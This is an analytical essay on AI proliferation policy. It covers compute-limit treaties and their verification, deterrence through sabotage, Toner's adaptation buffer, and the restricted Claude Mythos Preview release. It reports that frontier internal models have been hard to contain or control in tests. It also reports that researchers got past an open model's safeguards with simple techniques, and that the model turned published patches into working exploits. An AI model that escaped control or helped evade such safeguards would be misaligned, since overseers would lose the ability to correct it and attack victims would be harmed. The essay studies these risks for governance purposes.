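Publication is a unilateralist situation because one developer's decision gives everyone access. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous capability, and each judged independently whether to do so. If publication were clearly harmful (V\* = −2), the chance that at least one would publish is 21% by the formula for the unilateralist's curse. If the harm were less obvious (V\* = −1), the chance would be 82%.

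The formula assumes that developers care only about the common good, but companies also publish models to win users and to weaken competitors who charge for access. This probably makes publication more likely than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that developers' errors are independent. They are not fully independent, which makes it somewhat less likely that one developer publishes while the others hold back.

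In this situation, the leaders' restraint keeps a capability from spreading for only a limited time. If OpenAI withheld a model's weights and Moonshot AI published those of an equally capable model 93 days later, OpenAI's decision would have kept the capability from the public for about three months. Once one developer has published, another does little further harm by doing the same, so even cautious companies have much less reason to hold back.

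Open models let researchers study AI without a company's permission and let firms keep their data on their own computers. For most models released so far, these benefits may well outweigh the harm. But the same developers will have to judge each new model, and if they misjudge a catastrophic capability even once, they cannot undo the release.

### How reckless are the developers?

The number of developers is easier to estimate than the share who are reckless. Written policies give some evidence about that share, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027, so having one increasingly shows only that a company obeys the law.

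Refusing to sign a pledge is also weak evidence. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration promising outside testing "where appropriate", while Google and Meta did not. But Google had signed the White House accord two months earlier, and the Paris declaration sets no common limits on risk, so a careless company could have signed it without changing anything.

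Employees' views may be more informative, since they have seen the unreleased models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many people at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. They also disagree about whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

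These disputes may be a sign of caution, since both companies have kept their strongest models from the public and Anthropic has postponed a training run. But both had already built models that many of their own staff consider unsafe to release, and both are still building more. Less cautious companies might not have had such disputes, or journalists might not have heard about them. Much less is known about the developers just behind these two, so the lack of similar reports from Moonshot AI or Z.ai is not reassuring.

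The leaders of AI companies are probably also more optimistic than most experts. Barnett argues that they tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it. Someone who thought the technology too dangerous would be unlikely to found such a company or stay for long.

With so few developers, the chance that at least one is reckless is more useful than the average share who are. If each developer independently had a one-in-five chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one would be 49% among the three at the frontier and 95% among all 13. Bostrom's figure of one in a million suggests that, among a million people able to run a published model, about one would want to destroy civilization. That person could wait for a sufficiently dangerous model to appear online instead of training one.

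## A training-compute limit that must tighten as more actors become capable

Stopping a few companies from training a dangerous model would be easier than stopping a million people from using it afterwards. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, because they think developers are not on course to learn to control it in time.

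The main proposed tool for nonproliferation is a limit on training compute. It works only while dangerous training takes more chips than anyone can hide. As training methods improve, dangerous training takes fewer chips, so the limit has to fall and the controls have to cover more people.

### What the draft would restrict

The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

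| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Over 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. People could keep using those models.

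The draft also sets a hardware limit in terms of H100s, an Nvidia chip that AI companies used widely in 2025. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 at the time, would have to be in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s need about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24, so a group with a smaller cluster could reach the banned level only very slowly.

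Countries would have 120 days to list their larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, while inspectors checked the work by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning declared computations. Slow cables between the chips would help prevent training, which requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does.

Inspectors would also follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This is practical because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

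The United States and China would lead the agreement, and at first only they would have a veto. Each would use its own spies and satellites to look for cheating. If a state kept breaking the rules, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

### How fast the limit has to fall

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today. The drafters assume, somewhat optimistically, that one H100 can do 10^22 operations in about four months, so training the model in that time would take 10,000 H100s. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed falls a thousandfold in 3.9 years. The table also gives the draft's deadline for finding clusters of each size once the agreement takes effect.

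| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for four months | Deadline for finding such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | Day 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 | Day 10 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 | Day 100 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 | Two years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 | None |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 | None |
| 6 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 0.2 | None |

At first, the regime only has to monitor the owners of large data centres. Ten thousand H100s draw seven megawatts, and intelligence agencies can probably find a site that size. After a year or two, the regime also has to cover smaller data centres, start-ups and universities. The drafters are unsure how easy it would be to find clusters of 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

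After four years, eight chips are enough. They would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices and draw less than six kilowatts, so they could run in a garage. After six years, a good gaming computer could do the arithmetic, though it might lack the memory. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable once a single consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model.

As more actors become capable, a regime has to stop a larger share of attempts. Suppose each capable actor has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and society tolerates a total annual risk of 0.1%. With 100 owners of large data centres, no regime is necessary. A regime has to stop 99% of attempts if there are 10,000 owners of small clusters, and 99.999% if there are ten million owners of powerful home computers.

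Chips that inspectors have already missed also become more dangerous over time. A thousand hidden H100s are a tenth of what one dangerous project needs today, but in four years they would be enough for about 130 at once. The drafters think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A low limit gives some margin for error. If training a dangerous model takes at least 10^26 operations today, a limit of 10^24 remains low enough until training becomes a hundred times more efficient. That takes 2.6 years if efficiency grows sixfold each year, 4.2 years if it grows threefold, and 13 or 14 months if it grows sixtyfold, the highest estimate Barnett cites.

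Some of the margin is already gone. The drafters chose the 10^24 limit with the methods of mid-2025 in mind. If training efficiency has improved sixfold per year since then, it would be about eleven times higher after sixteen months. To permit only models as capable as the drafters intended, the limit would now have to be about 9 × 10^22, and the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one or two.

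The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would give an international agency a similar power. Such a power would probably become harder to use as the controls affected more voters and companies.

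Other proposals raise the threshold over time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes extra checks for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Governments would raise that figure so that they only had to deal with the five to ten biggest companies. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it lets more and more actors build what only the leaders could build before. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level would have missed them.

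### Why the draft restricts research

The limit could stay where it is if training methods stopped improving. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on distributed training, which could let a developer do without large data centres. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

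Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would move the regime down more than one row of the table as soon as people learned of it. An entirely new approach to AI might need so few chips that the limit would be useless.

A ban on research is hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers developed about half the innovations in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them at full size takes enough chips to attract attention.

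Few people can do this work, which also makes it easier to monitor. By one estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Inspectors could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. By contrast, millions of people know enough about AI to use published methods.

Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the thousandfold fall would take almost forty years instead of four, even at 10%. That is probably too optimistic, because those who carried on could concentrate on the most promising ideas, and researchers in a secret government programme would not fear arrest by their own government. If a tenth of the effort still produced a third of the progress, the thousandfold fall would take about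 12 years.

AI systems that do the research themselves could make the ban much weaker, because tracking human experts would then reveal little. But Scher notes that governments could monitor AI systems very closely without raising the same moral and legal objections as spying on people.

### Once a dangerous model exists

The draft would let people keep running existing models because it found no clear sign, as of August 2025, that any was dangerous enough to need tighter controls. That may no longer be true. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training cannot stop people from using it.

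Control then has to move from the tens of thousands of chips used in training to the few that can run the model. The draft allows an unmonitored cluster to have up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which is enough to run the best open models, so someone could legally run one without any inspector knowing. Ten thousand H100s in one data centre are easy to watch, but split into groups of 13, they could run such a model in about 770 separate places.

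To control use, inspectors would have to find all those places and check what the chips were doing. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or allow the chips to run only approved models. Barnett would apply these controls to any model that can do much of the work of AI research, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself, because people could use it to find better training methods without a large training run.

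If only one company has the model, there are fewer places to watch, but other governments can't be sure that no copies have left the company. Nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy, so Barnett would keep the developer under surveillance, though he warns that a copy may have escaped before the surveillance starts. He considers creating such a model almost impossible to reverse, so a regime has to act before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

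### Deterrence among a few states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a term that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. For terrorists and other rogue actors, the paper proposes nonproliferation instead.

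A simple calculation shows when a threat of sabotage should deter a state. Let G be what the state would gain from success, L what it would lose if its rivals stopped it, and d the probability that they do. An attempt is worth (1 − d)G − dL to the state, which is below zero when

d > G / (G + L)

Rivals have to stop just over half of all attempts if the gain equals the loss, and over 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

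Abecassis doubts that rivals could do this. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he argues that deterrence needs a line that others can see a state crossing, a threat they can carry out, and a target that cares enough about the threatened harm. Superintelligence might offer world domination, while sabotage might only delay a state's efforts to build it. He notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, but a state that crossed it might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond.

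Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most forecasts put months or years between that point and superintelligence. They add that threats are useful even if they only slow a state down or make it choose safer methods. They argue that sabotage is possible because a frontier project needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critique in AI Frontiers, argues that rivals would have more trouble seeing each other's progress than the plan assumes.

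The two sides disagree less than this dispute suggests. Abecassis wants states to draw earlier lines, at chip factories or large data centres, where cheating is easier to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will push rivals to accept inspections. Either plan could work reasonably well if a few governments controlled every project that mattered.

### Why threats do not reach everyone else

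Hendrycks and Khoja's case for sabotage depends on frontier projects being huge, but if the number of chips needed falls sixfold each year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take eight in four years. No government can attack a cluster it hasn't found, and a group that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear an attack.

Even a very effective threat will fail to deter some actors if there are enough of them. If each actor had a 99% chance of being deterred, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one of two states went ahead, but about 100 of 10,000 small groups would. Inspections also become less effective as the number of sites grows. The draft agreement allows 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, which may be plenty for a few dozen large data centres. In a country with a thousand suspicious garages and offices, inspectors could visit only 2% of them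 each year.

Some actors don't care about punishment. For them L is zero and the formula gives a required d of 100%, so only certain failure would deter them. These actors include the apocalyptic residual, and perhaps people who believe a superintelligence would protect them from any punishment.

Governments have to prevent such actors from making the attempt. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. Scher lists police methods such as search warrants, undercover operations and rewards for informants. He cites an American programme against financial fraud that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. These methods can catch people whom the threat of a missile strike would not deter, but the police would have to catch nearly all of them.

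### Cost and intrusion

The drafters accept that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI, companies would lose money, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. They also accept that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that the present race threatens freedom more, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so the rules would hardly affect ordinary users.

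This answer is convincing while dangerous training still takes hundreds of chips, but much less so once a home computer is enough. The drafters are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. The agreement can therefore stay fairly unintrusive only if the ban on research works. If the ban fails, governments have to choose between monitoring computers in people's homes and accepting a growing risk.

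### States that stay outside

The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. The nuclear regime has survived four holdouts because a state with a bomb can still be deterred from using it. A single uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough for a catastrophe, so this agreement can't allow even one holdout.

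States outside the agreement would get no new AI chips. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. These rules give states strong incentives to join and stay while training a dangerous model takes thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. The incentives weaken as training requires fewer chips, because a state could eventually train such a model with chips it already had.

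The threat of force is itself dangerous, because a strike on a data centre could start a war and the intelligence behind it could be wrong. The draft would permit force only as a last resort and would have the United States and China review each case afterwards, but a review could not undo a mistaken attack.

Cheating by the United States or China would be the hardest case. Both must approve a surprise inspection, so either could apparently block one on its own territory. A refusal would alarm the other side but would not show whether there was a secret project. Barnett expects both countries to resist inspections of military data centres. He takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

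### Where the danger starts

Nobody knows how much training it takes to make a model dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 and dozens of other models exceeded the proposed limit without causing a catastrophe, so the limit might ban many useful and harmless models. The drafters reply that developers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They would rather lose some benefits by setting the limit too low than risk a fatal mistake by setting it too high.

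Suppose that, with today's methods, the danger starts somewhere between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the starting point. A limit of 10^26 then has a 50% chance of being too high. A limit of 10^24 is safe at first, but if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it has a 25% chance of being too high after 15 months and a 50% chance after 31.

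Under the same assumption, there is a 75% chance that a limit of 10^25 would also have been safe at the start, in which case the lower limit would have banned useful models without making anyone safer. Someone who takes a 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction seriously will probably still prefer the lower limit, but someone who thinks the danger is far smaller will not.

Barnett warns that there may be no clear sign when it becomes too late to regain control. He recommends starting now with cheaper steps, such as tracking chips and keeping chip production in a few countries, which would leave governments free to decide on a halt later.

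### How much time a leaky regime buys

A regime can delay the danger even if it can't find every cluster. Suppose again that a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, and that inspectors find every cluster above a certain size. The table shows how soon a group with a cluster just below that size could train the model in four months. In the last column, limits on research slow a sixfold yearly gain to a third of its pace.

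| Inspectors find every cluster above | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain | Sixfold, slowed to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 100 H100s | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 H100s | 5.9 years | 3.6 years | 10.8 years |
| 1 H100 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 15.4 years |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, finding clusters a tenth as large adds only about 15 months of delay. But slowing research to a third of its pace triples every delay. If efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, inspectors who could find every cluster larger than a single chip would still gain little more than two years.

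These delays disappear if inspectors miss one large cluster whose owner is willing to use it. Missing a fixed share of all projects, including large ones, is therefore worse than missing only the small ones. If ten groups a year could build a dangerous model and the regime stopped nine of them, the first dangerous model would be built after about a year on average.

The plan is for a halt that could last for decades, which better inspections alone would not provide. Even if inspectors found every cluster above 16 H100s, the delay would reach 36 years only if research slowed to about a tenth of its present pace. The plan therefore depends most on the ban on research, although half the innovations Scher describes needed fewer chips than inspectors could reliably find.

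## Restricting access until defences are ready

As dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, a regime that tries to keep it from everyone has to watch more and more people. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that this is the wrong way to deal with terrorists and others who would misuse AI. She proposes delaying the spread of a dangerous capability for a limited time and using that time to prepare. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

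### Toner's argument

In her response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Toner accepts most of the case for strict controls. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon, that some people would try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. The paper, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes keeping dangerous models from rogue actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. If the aim is to stop such models from ever spreading, Toner sees few other options.

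Toner objects to the aim because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A government that wants to slow the race for the most advanced AI can watch the few largest computing clusters, but in a couple of years, a model that can help a novice make smallpox may run on a laptop. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up checking anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

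The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly compares AI nonproliferation with nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with uranium as a bottleneck.

Under Toner's plan, the leading developers reach a capability first and keep the model private. Governments and companies then know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can sometimes use the model itself to prepare. They might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies improve their security. By the time many people have the capability, fewer attacks should succeed and those that do should cause less harm.

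She also wants to lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying open releases. So she favours some restrictions, as long as they are limited and temporary. In her experience, many supporters of nonproliferation turn out to want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two.

### How fast defences have to improve

In the basic relation, R ≈ N · a · (1 − c), if N rises tenfold and coverage stays the same, a must fall tenfold to keep the risk constant. In the earlier example of a million people able to run a published model, a regime had to stop 90% of attempts to reduce the yearly risk to 0.1%. Defences that made 90% of attempts fail could achieve the same reduction without the regime. The risk would also be 0.1% if a regime stopped half the attempts and defences defeated 80% of the rest.

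The time available depends on the length of the buffer. The table assumes that defences halve the per-actor risk at regular intervals, and gives the longest interval that keeps the total risk from rising.

| Length of buffer | If N rises tenfold | If N rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks |
| 1 year | 3.6 months | 5 weeks |
| 2 years | 7.2 months | 10 weeks |

The task is easier if the newcomers are less dangerous than the people who were already capable. In Righetti's scenario for biology, AI raises the number of capable people elevenfold but the total risk only sevenfold. To bring the risk back to its old level, defences would then have to make about 86% of attempts fail.

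### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to Toner's plan. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a computer, and it did nearly all of this without human help. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

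On 7 April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, so that one repair would protect many people. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would release them carelessly.

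Defenders had little warning of Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, so anyone planning by the trend would have expected a model this capable around November.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, so the 200 or so with access were at most about 0.1% of the defenders likely to need it.

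A private company made these choices, and a government could overrule them. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to the next version, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. In October it opened a three-level access programme to which security professionals can apply.

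### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to an update to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

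| Serious flaws in open-source projects | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious after checking | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The figure is low partly because the count was taken early, as maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But several maintainers were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model. So the main shortage was of people to check and repair code, and a longer buffer would help only if someone paid for more people.

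A repair also has to reach users, and until they install it, publishing it can help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to people's browsers. They gave these to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, which worked out the original flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, the model could make a web page that let an attacker read files on a visitor's computer.

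### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI was close behind from the start. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic's announcement. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, said that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. The researchers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger, but an American government centre called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

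GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes it as close. The lag Barry measured would put it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

There is less doubt about Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated computer networks and found them about equally good at attacking. Mythos 5, released in June, is better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it removed hacking data before releasing the weights. If so, this did not stop the model from performing about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

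The buffer therefore lasted four to seven months. In June Anthropic had expected many rivals to have such models in six to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. Earlier buffers were longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open models' lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

### Would an open release have been fine?

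Some people doubt the delay was necessary. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. His evidence was that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for about four months when GLM-5.3 came out. A calm September could mean that such models were never very dangerous, or that this head start had worked.

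Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical flaws and reported hacks that people called "Black October". He largely stands by his earlier view but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack; a hacker using the Firefox flaw, for example, would still have to get people to visit a website. Defenders had also found many of the newly reported flaws and were fixing them.

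The delay probably did some good, since Mozilla and others fixed serious flaws before an open model could find them. It is very hard to say how much harm it prevented.

### Resilience and defensive technology

Toner is one of several people who would put most of the effort into defence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their approach resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They would place most defences outside the AI model, for example by improving email filters instead of relying on models to refuse to write fraudulent emails. They also warn that leaving powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and protection against airborne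 disease. He hopes these can make people safer without giving a central authority more power.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful work along with harmful work. They want societies to adapt to AI as well as restrict it. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to end up looking like fraud prevention. Banks can tolerate some fraud because a single case seldom ruins them, so the comparison works best for AI harms that are similarly survivable.

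*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models can push people towards smuggled chips and foreign providers, where nobody monitors their use. The restrictions would also hurt poorer countries most. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs, so for many others an open model is the main way to have AI of their own.

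Gomes would leave the weights public and build controls into new chips. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models, and regularly report their compliance with the rules. But chips without these features will keep working for years, and thirteen of them can run today's best open models. Gomes replies that making evasion much harder is enough, since door locks don't stop every burglary either. But a standard that is sensible for burglary is too weak for an attack that only has to succeed once. His plan is also itself a fairly intrusive nonproliferation regime, since it would eventually cover every advanced AI chip.

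A more moderate proposal, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), would let developers publish more capable models as they demonstrate that doing so is safe. This resembles Anthropic's levels of access, except that a developer can't withdraw published weights if the demonstration turns out to be wrong.

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) says the spread of AI is unlikely to produce a "vulnerable world" like Bostrom's. He compares it to climate change, in which many people's actions gradually add up. Dangerous capabilities would spread without safeguards only through many separate decisions, so developers and the public could still choose differently. But many separate decisions are also a reason for worry, because of the unilateralist's curse. Kembery himself recommends slowing down or even pausing before any irreversible step, which he says includes publishing weights.

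### Do many capable actors check one another?

Some supporters of open models argue that having many capable actors makes everyone safer. Lambert says that open models are "providing balance", because defenders everywhere can use them too. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. The argument resembles Waltz's claim that more nuclear states would lead to more caution, but it relies on defenders fixing weaknesses rather than on states fearing retaliation.

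If defenders search a program for flaws ten times as fast as attackers do, they will find any given flaw first ten times out of eleven, or 91% of the time. If an open model makes both sides ten times faster, the figure is still 91%. If the model mostly helps defenders who had no good tools before, the figure rises.

Faster discovery of flaws shifts the balance towards attackers if repairs don't speed up too. Anthropic reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If attackers would take 100 weeks on average to find a particular flaw, they have a 2% chance of finding it during those two weeks. If they search ten times faster, the chance is 18%. To bring it back to 2%, maintainers would have to fix the flaw in a day and a half.

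An attacker also needs only one flaw that others have missed. If a program has 20 serious flaws and defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each one in time, there is an 88% chance that at least one remains. Even at 99% per flaw, the chance that at least one remains is 18%. This matters less for most software, because an intruder usually needs several flaws to do much damage, and victims can often restore their systems afterwards.

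Developers can also check each other by testing rival models, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Publishing the results warned defenders, but it couldn't remove the model from anyone's computer. Similarly, a biologist who learns that another has released a virus can help make a vaccine but can't undo the release.

### When one success is enough

Defences work best when harm accumulates across separate attacks. If they stop 90% of ordinary cyberattacks, losses fall by roughly 90%, and defenders learn from the attacks that get through.

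This kind of learning is not possible with a disease that could kill billions after one release. With 8,000 would-be attackers, defences and controls together would have to keep successes to the earlier limit of one in 800,000 attempts.

Biological defences would also take most countries years to build. Toner suggests better vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and outbreak detection systems. If open models reach dangerous biological skills as quickly as they reached Mythos Preview's hacking skills, countries will have only a few months. But some of these measures work against many diseases, so governments can start before they know which one an attacker will choose. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

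Dangerous capabilities may also arrive faster than societies can adapt to them. Suppose a new one appears every six months, and each spreads widely six months after it appears but takes 18 months from its appearance to prepare for. Each would then be widely available for a year before defences were ready, and about two capabilities would be in that gap at any time. Toner accepts this problem, and says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

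She still thinks preparing is better than trying to block access indefinitely. Local governments, companies and individuals can improve defences without waiting for a worldwide agreement. Strict controls also may not last. On the earlier figures, a limit on training compute without an effective ban on research might delay a dangerous model by one to five years. That would give people a longer adaptation buffer, but the world would be safer afterwards only if they had used it to prepare.

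For a disease that could end civilization, neither approach seems enough on its own. A government facing such a disease would want as long a delay as it could enforce, even if that meant considerably less openness, because each extra year gives it time to build more defences.

### Systems their own builders cannot control

Toner says her argument does not apply to AI that escapes human control. People have long experience adapting to criminals with dangerous tools, but no experience dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

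The adaptation buffer depends on the first developer being able to use a new model safely while others prepare. If the developer can't control the model, the danger begins before the capability spreads. Giving the model to trusted defenders would then expose more organisations to it. Keeping it inside the company would not solve the problem either, as Anthropic has said.

Wider access could make a loss of control more likely. Barnett and Scher warn that if models able to help with AI research spread, more actors would be able to develop frontier AI, and getting all of them to pause would be harder.

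For this danger, Toner is open to controls on the largest projects. She thinks export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but could limit how many actors can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. She also thinks features built into chips are a promising way to verify an agreement between the United States and China. She could therefore consistently reject permanent controls on misuse and still support a limit on training compute for frontier AI.

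But if AI becomes uncontrollable at some fixed level of capability, her original objection would apply to such a limit as training got cheaper. A society can prepare for more hackers by fixing its software, but nobody yet knows how to protect it from an AI that its own builder can't control.
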